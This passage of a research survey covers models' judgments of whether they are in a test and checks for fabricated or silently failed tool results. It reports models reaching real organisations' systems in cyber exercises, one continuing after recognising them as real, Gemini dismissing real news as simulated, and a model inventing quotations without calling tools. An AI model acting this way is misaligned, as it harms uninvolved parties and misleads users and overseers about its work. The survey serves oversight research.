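The models were biased towards calling things tests, but the strength of this bias depends on how the question is worded. In a comment on the report, Fabien Roger of Anthropic said he had asked Claude Sonnet 4 similar questions about requests from inside the company. With a neutral question, the model consistently called 94 of 100 requests real, and the other six may actually have been tests. When the question instead came from a supposed auditor who said that some conversations may be synthetic, the model mistook far more real requests for tests, even when they were obviously normal work.

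The project grew into a larger study by Needham and colleagues, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, report that the best model in that study scored 0.83 overall, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.95 on agent transcripts. Their own benchmark uses 746 transcripts and includes newer models. Its twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model from each of the three commercial developers did better than its predecessors. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores don't show whether models have improved overall.

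The score measures how well a model ranks tests above real use, so it can be high even if the model calls nearly everything a test. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used two questions to have six models judge whether real programming sessions were evaluations. The models answered "evaluation" about half the time, although none of the sessions were. On some benchmarks, three of the strongest models gave that answer more than 83% of the time. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an answer of "evaluation" may raise the odds that a session is a test by a factor of less than two.

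The verdicts also depended on which model had written the transcript. Every judge found real sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most convincing. Comparing tests run on one model with real transcripts from another may therefore measure differences in writing style. As with the prefilled answers, a model can reach the right verdict from a clue that has little to do with the question.

All these studies ask the model directly. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to notice unprompted. But the results are an upper limit only if the model answers honestly and the question itself doesn't distort the ranking, and Li and colleagues could not fully check either condition.

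### Gemini 3 and the date

In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025", he wrote in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. When he repeatedly tried to prove the date, the model suggested that he was trying to mislead it. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024 and it had no internet connection at first. Once online, it accepted the date and apologised.

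In this exchange, the model rejected the user's evidence, and a working search tool corrected it. But a model can also reject real search results. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, a first-hand account from February 2026, quotes the reasoning Gemini 3 Pro displayed when answering questions about current events. When asked about a radio show the vice president had hosted, the model found real news but called the results "almost certainly simulated". It took the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as further evidence that this was a test.

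Gemini nevertheless planned to answer as if the results were true. When the user asked who led the Department of War, it gave the right name, although it had reasoned that the news reports looked like an alternate reality or satire. According to the account, Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer but spent a lot of time on such doubts.

Other users reported similar behaviour. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer who asked the model to edit a non-fiction newsletter found that it treated the text as fiction because of the date. In April 2025, a user of the previous version reported in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model had attributed real dates to a faulty system clock. When the user questioned this, the model apologised and then said that April 2025 was "only about a year from now". These individual reports don't show how common the problem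 is, and the users may have seen a summary of the model's reasoning.

The inference is wrong even if the model doesn't know the real date. People use a model after its training data ends, often for a year or more, so it should expect to see a later date in real use. It would see the same date in most tests, so the likelihood ratio is close to one and the date is almost no evidence of whether the search results are real. Unfamiliar news is equally weak evidence, because there is always news after the training data ends.

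### A real network taken for a simulation

A model can make the same mistake when it acts on its surroundings. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had reached the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity exercises. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the exercises. Anthropic's account of what the models believed is based mainly on their written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

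In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 at first mistook a real company for the fictional one in its exercise. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop. In two of them, it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Early in Anthropic's exercise, Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, and wrote that its plan would not be acceptable if so. It then concluded that the environment was staged. It didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine, and it took the year 2026 as proof of staging. It never went back to the question, and it explained later responses from real automated systems as scripted parts of the exercise. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated tasks, the same model once concluded from a genuine certificate that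 the environment was real.

The third model, an internal research version, also assumed at first that everything it reached was simulated. When it later found that one machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, it concluded that the machine was real and stopped without anyone telling it to. Anthropic notes that this was the newest of the three models but warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

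Anthropic also says the models' mistake was arguably reasonable, since they had been told something false and good simulations contain realistic details. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about simulations is sound. A realistic website is about as likely in a good simulation as on the real internet, so seeing one shouldn't lead a model to reject an instruction it has reason to trust. If the model has been told that there is no internet, a working connection to many unrelated outside systems is stronger evidence that this is false, because someone would have had to build all of those systems for the simulation. The unrelated cloud account was evidence of this kind, but the year and the unfamiliar certificates were not.

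### Comparing the costs

When a model is taking actions, mistaking a simulation for reality usually does little harm. Developers want the model to treat a test as real, and the worst likely outcome is that it is more careful than it needed to be. A model that takes a real situation for a simulation, however, can harm people who have nothing to do with the exercise.

Let p be the probability that the surroundings are simulated. Treating them as simulated has a lower expected cost only if

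p / (1 − p) > cost of mistaking reality for a simulation / cost of mistaking a simulation for reality

If the first mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the second, p has to exceed 99.9%. The recognition studies don't support that much confidence. Even the best model in *EvalDetectBench* ranked a real transcript above a test about one time in nine. A challenge with a checkable answer wouldn't help, since a simulator with access to an interpreter can pass it.

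When the model only reads and reports results, the two errors are closer in how much harm they can do. A patient could take the wrong amount of a drug if the model treats a made-up dose from a simulated search as real, or if it dismisses a newly lowered dose from a real search as made up. Which error is worse depends on the question and on how often each kind of tool appears in that deployment.

A model can guard against both kinds of mistake by treating its actions as real while still doubting the results. For example, an agent that suspects a hotel's booking system is simulated can refrain from making extra bookings to find out, and tell the user that it couldn't confirm the first one. Gemini acted as if the task were real when it answered from news that it took for fiction, but it didn't tell the user about its doubts. In that case, the user would have gained little from hearing that the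 news might be made up.

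## Records from deployed systems and checks outside the model

In most experiments so far, researchers planted the fault and knew where to look for it, but in a deployed system someone has to discover the fault first. Operating records show how this happens, and they contain facts that a model can only infer, such as whether a search ran.

### An error message that became a news analysis

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, documents eight weeks of failures in a personal assistant that the author owns and runs. The assistant had about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its results to Wu through messaging apps. One of its digests analysed a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened:

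1. A nightly job sent about 290 notes to a language model in batches to extract interesting signals. A malformed character in some scraped text cut one request short.
2. The receiving program rejected the request with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
3. A logging function wrote this message to the channel that the next program read as data, so the message ended up in the cache where the signals belonged.
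4. A second model call, which had to find themes across the cached signals, received error messages and wrote an analysis of a crisis.
5. The system sent the analysis to Wu as a routine digest.

The error had a failure status at step 2, but by step 4 only its text remained, so the failure had become silent. Wu's main fix was to send log messages to a separate channel, using a single redirection operator.

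Wu counts 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation. In four of them, the system turned errors or misplaced text into false statements. In one of the four, the system had stored an alert in the chat history as an ordinary assistant message. When Wu asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for changing the computer's disk permissions. In another, a fallback script produced the false statement without a model. After a model call failed, the script sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that a model had written it.

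A person reading the output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, but that comparison is partly circular, because failures that tests caught early never entered the study. Wu also warns that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

Records like these can show that a failure happened and trace its causes in detail, but not how common such failures are. Wu counts incidents rather than failures per tool call, and the records leave out failures that nobody has noticed. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped build the system and draft the paper, and no independent annotator checked the labels.

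### Matching an answer to the log

The harness runs the model's tool calls, so it can log each one with its arguments, result and any error. If the model invents a search result, the invented text appears in the model's context, but the log has no record of that search.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a way to check answers against such a log. The steps below apply it to the Aldermere library. The status in step 1 comes from a later system, described in *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026), that separates completed calls from tool errors, crashes and calls rejected before they ran.

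1. The harness runs the search and stores an identifier, the tool's name, the query, the result, the number of pages found and the status.
2. It gives the model the result and the identifier.
3. The model answers "The library opens at nine" and tags this claim with the identifier of the search it relied on.
4. A separate program looks up the identifier. If the log has no such call, the claim fails.
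5. If the call exists, the program checks that it succeeded and that the opening time appears in the stored result.
6. If the model instead claims that the search found nothing, the program checks that the number of pages is zero.

| Case | What the log contains | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Nothing ran; the model wrote the result | No matching call | The claim fails |
| (b) Truthful empty result | A successful call with no pages | "No pages found" passes; invented hours fail |
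| (c) Tool failed, signalled | A call with an error | Any claimed result fails |
| (c) Tool failed, silent | A successful call that returned a cookie notice | Invented hours fail, but a wrong value that the tool returned passes |
| (d) Someone else invented the result | A successful call that returned plausible hours | The claim passes |

The check compares the answer with the log, so it can't detect errors in the log itself. An assistant that reports a bank balance of "#Zx!!" passes if the tool returned that string. The truncated sales table from the fault-injection experiments is even harder to catch. The agent's total of 32,000 appeared in none of the rows, and a program that recalculated it from the same half of the table would confirm it. In case (d), the developer knows that the tool is a simulator, but the check can use this only if the developer has recorded it.

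A matching value can also have the wrong meaning. If the library's page lists a children's story hour at 9:00, a simple text search would find a match for the claim that the library opens at 9:00. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim to an exact passage, the version of the source and the sequence of steps that led to the claim. A reader can then open the passage and see that 9:00 is the time of the story hour.

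### A correct answer from an unopened document

A model can give a correct answer without consulting the source. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, found this while testing models for a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from component datasheets. A Qwen model gave the correct value for every test question, but it had made no tool calls and had invented the supporting quotations.

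A formatting setting had caused the problem. It was meant to give the final answer a fixed structure, but Qwen's server enforced that structure from the first token, which blocked the token that begins a tool call. The correct values probably came from the prompts, which Ye and Lin later discovered had been leaking the answers during this period. After they fixed the leak, they tested Qwen with no document tools, and it got none of the values right.

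They then wrote two rules that check only which tools a model called. One flags an answer if the model never opened or navigated the datasheet. The other flags it if the model navigated the datasheet but never used the text search or table extraction tools, which could serve as a second check.

To test the rules, Ye and Lin planted 50 silent failures. For each of 25 questions, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 once without the navigation tools and once without the checking tools, and inserted a correct value as the answer in each run. The rules flagged all 50 runs, while comparing the answers with the datasheet flagged none. The rules also caught 32 of 32 planted failures with GPT-5.1 and 21 of 21 with Qwen.

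These perfect scores mainly show that the code works, because the researchers had removed exactly the tools that the rules look for. It is more informative that the rules raised no false alarms in 207 normal, correct runs. But those runs repeat the same 25 questions, so Ye and Lin calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 4% counting each combination of question and model once, or about 11% counting each question once.

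Another 100 runs tested failures that the rules can't detect because the models still call the expected tools. In 50 of these runs, every tool call returned empty content. In the other 50, the tools worked normally but served the datasheet of an unrelated motor driver. Claude and GPT-5.1 withheld an answer in 92 runs. They gave a value in the other eight, two with empty content and six with the wrong datasheet, and all eight values were wrong.

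Claude gave a value for 17 of 25 questions when it had no document tools, compared with 1 of 25 when the tools returned empty content. Seven of the 17 values were correct, and all seven came with a made-up quotation. A rule that requires a navigation call would flag all of these answers. Ye and Lin don't explain why Claude answered so much more often without tools.

Searching the intended datasheet for the model's quotation can flag wrong-document runs. Eleven of these runs included a quotation, and none of the quotations appeared in the intended datasheet. In five of the eleven, the model had already declined to give a value, so a flag would add little.

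### Checking the result before the model uses it

A program can also check a tool's result as it arrives. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites the invented Hugging Face crisis as a motivation. The paper's monitor learns rules from normal runs, such as that a price is always positive, that a returned flight number matches the one requested, or that a currency has appeared before. It also checks for missing fields, wrong data types and broken arithmetic relations between fields.

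If a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it on with a note that names the broken rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent can ignore the note. The monitor makes no model calls and doesn't use the task's solution.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the monitor on 80 tasks with silent faults from ToolMaze, a benchmark by Zhu and colleagues. Across two DeepSeek and two Qwen models, completion rose from 35 of 320 runs (10.9%) to 90 (28.1%). A fifth model, MiniMax M3, improved from 5 to 20 of 80. More than 70% of runs still failed with the monitor. The prompt warned of unexpected tool results both with and without the monitor, so the warning alone does not explain the improvement.

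A further experiment separated the warning from the list of tools. Two DeepSeek models each attempted 57 tasks in three versions.

| What the agent received with every tool result | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 29 |
| A general warning that the result may be unreliable | 30 |
| The same warning and a list of recovery tools | 43 |

The list accounted for the measurable gain. The warning's failure is less surprising, because it accompanied every result, good or bad, and so gave no evidence about which ones were faulty. In another test, agents completed 33 tasks when the warning and the list came with the suspicious result and 32 when they came with the next normal one, so the timing made no visible difference. None of the experiments tried a warning without the list on only the suspicious results. They could also have missed effects smaller than about 18 percentage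 points.

The gain in completion is therefore weak evidence about whether the models had noticed the faults. Some may have noticed but not known which tool to try next, and others may have switched tools only because the list prompted them to.

The monitor flagged 79.6% of silent faults in ToolMaze and 1.39% of normal results. These false alarms affected which tasks the agents completed. In runs without faults, the agents completed 74 of 114 tasks both with and without the monitor, but five of those tasks succeeded only with it and five others succeeded only without it.

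The rules had been learned on the same benchmark, so Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested faults that someone who hadn't seen the rules wrote based on Wu's incidents. Detection fell to about 46%. The monitor detected 83% of faults that showed up in structured values but only 22% of those inside plausible text. It flagged an error page presented as data in 3 of 10 cases with each model, so it would probably have missed the kind of failure that motivated it.

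Measuring completion also missed some effects of the faults from Wu's incidents. The monitor didn't raise completion on these tasks, since agents finished about two thirds of them anyway. But in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace the corrupted value, that value reached a later call or the final answer, and most of those runs still counted as successes.

### What a signature adds

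A log is useful as evidence only if nobody has changed it. A signed receipt is a log entry with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes. In Basu's system, the harness computes

signature = HMAC(identifier, tool name, hash of the input, hash of the output, time; secret key)

HMAC is a hash calculation that includes a secret key. The model never receives the key, so it can't produce a valid signature for a search that didn't run. If someone later edits the stored output, its hash no longer matches the receipt.

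Basu writes that changing the number of results would also invalidate the signature, but the published formula leaves that number out. A verifier can still recount the results from the original output, because the signature covers that output's hash.

The harness both signs and verifies these receipts, since HMAC uses the same key for both. As long as the log stays inside the harness, checking it for the call would expose an invented search even without a signature. The signature matters if the log passes through other software that could alter it. Maxwell's system keeps the signing key in a separate program between the agent and its tools, so other code in the agent's process can't forge receipts.

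But a valid signature shows only that the key holder recorded a particular output for a particular call. The output can still be false. The harness signs whatever it receives, including a cookie notice returned by the search tool or library hours invented by a simulator. Basu and Maxwell both say their systems don't protect against tools that return false data.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that the service receiving the call should sign the receipt instead. The service signs with a private key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner checks the signature with the service's public key. The owner could then find out if a company running the agent had altered its own record of what the agent did.

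Signing could also help with case (d). A simulator imitating the Aldermere library's website doesn't have the library's private key, so it couldn't sign as the library. But the real website could sign the wrong opening hours, and a service could cooperate with a dishonest operator.

A missing receipt, like an empty search result, is ambiguous. The agent may not have made the call, or the service may not issue receipts. Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue them.

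*Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning so that its servers can verify it when a developer sends it back. The signature protects the text that led to a tool call, but it doesn't show that the tool ran or what it returned.

### Cost and false alarms compared with asking the model

Basu compared the receipt system with asking the model the same question twice and flagging claims that differed. The test used 1,800 artificial answers, 1,200 of them with inserted errors such as a tool call that never happened or a wrong number of emails. The table adds the ToolMaze results, Maxwell's live test and the agents in Kraishan's experiment, which had not been specifically told to check. The fourth column assumes that 2% of the results or answers are faulty.

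| Check | Faults detected | False alarms | Alarms that would be correct | Added time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' own objections (Kraishan) | 58.8% | 26.8% | 4% | None |
| Asking the model twice (Basu) | 45% | 12% | 7% | 3–5 seconds, $0.03 |
| Receipts and claim matching (Basu) | 91% | 4% | 32% | 12 milliseconds |
| Receipts and claim matching (Maxwell) | 96% | 38% | 5% | 9 milliseconds |
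| Rules for tool results (Panthi and Abdelfattah) | 79.6% | 1.39% | 54% | About 7% of model costs |

Only Basu's two rows come from the same test, and even that comparison has problems. Basu inserted the errors into otherwise correct answers, so the test doesn't show whether a model would repeat its own fabrication if asked twice. The 91% is also hard to reconcile with the detection rates for the six equally common types of error, which average about 87%.

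Both receipt systems depend on software to identify what an answer claims, which is much less reliable than checking a signature. Maxwell's program rejected all 200 tampered receipts. In 60 live runs, where it had to match the agents' sentences to receipts, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but also flagged 13 of 34 legitimate answers. Basu's system relies partly on the model to tag its own claims, which Claude did correctly about 92% of the time and open models about 85%.

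Using another model as a judge doesn't remove this problem. On 250 benchmark cases, Maxwell gave the answer and the list of completed calls to two judge models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters. They were more than six percentage points less accurate than Maxwell's program, which scored 93.2%, and took over four times as long. Larger judges might do better.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also tried a reviewer model that examined each proposed tool call up to five times. It raised costs by 498%, compared with 7% for their monitor. The agents completed 35 of 160 tasks with the reviewer, 53 with the monitor and 29 with neither. But the reviewer saw the calls before they ran, so it could not reject a bad result.

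Asking the model still takes few tokens if the question is specific. The status line that Sethi and colleagues added uses only a few, and it catches blank or redacted values that a log would record as successes. Its false-alarm rate is unknown, so it can't be included in the table.

### When the check itself fails

Software outside the model can also treat a missing result as a good one. In Wu's system, 67 automated checks ran an empty piece of code for months and reported success each time. During a backup fault that lasted 60 days, the operating system blocked several diagnostic tools from reading the disk. The tools returned nothing, and Wu's system recorded this as "normal/empty".

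Ye and Lin found a similar gap in their live service, which searches the datasheet for each extracted value. In three audited runs, it couldn't find 17 of 84 values but gave no warning, because it was built to warn only if the search itself crashed. Some of those values may have been correct but formatted differently.

Checks also tend to cover failures that someone has already seen. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and concluded that the checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them, while those added afterwards would stop 13 from recurring. Wu now tests every new check by deliberately causing the fault it should detect, and found the 67 empty checks when a new check still passed during one of these tests.
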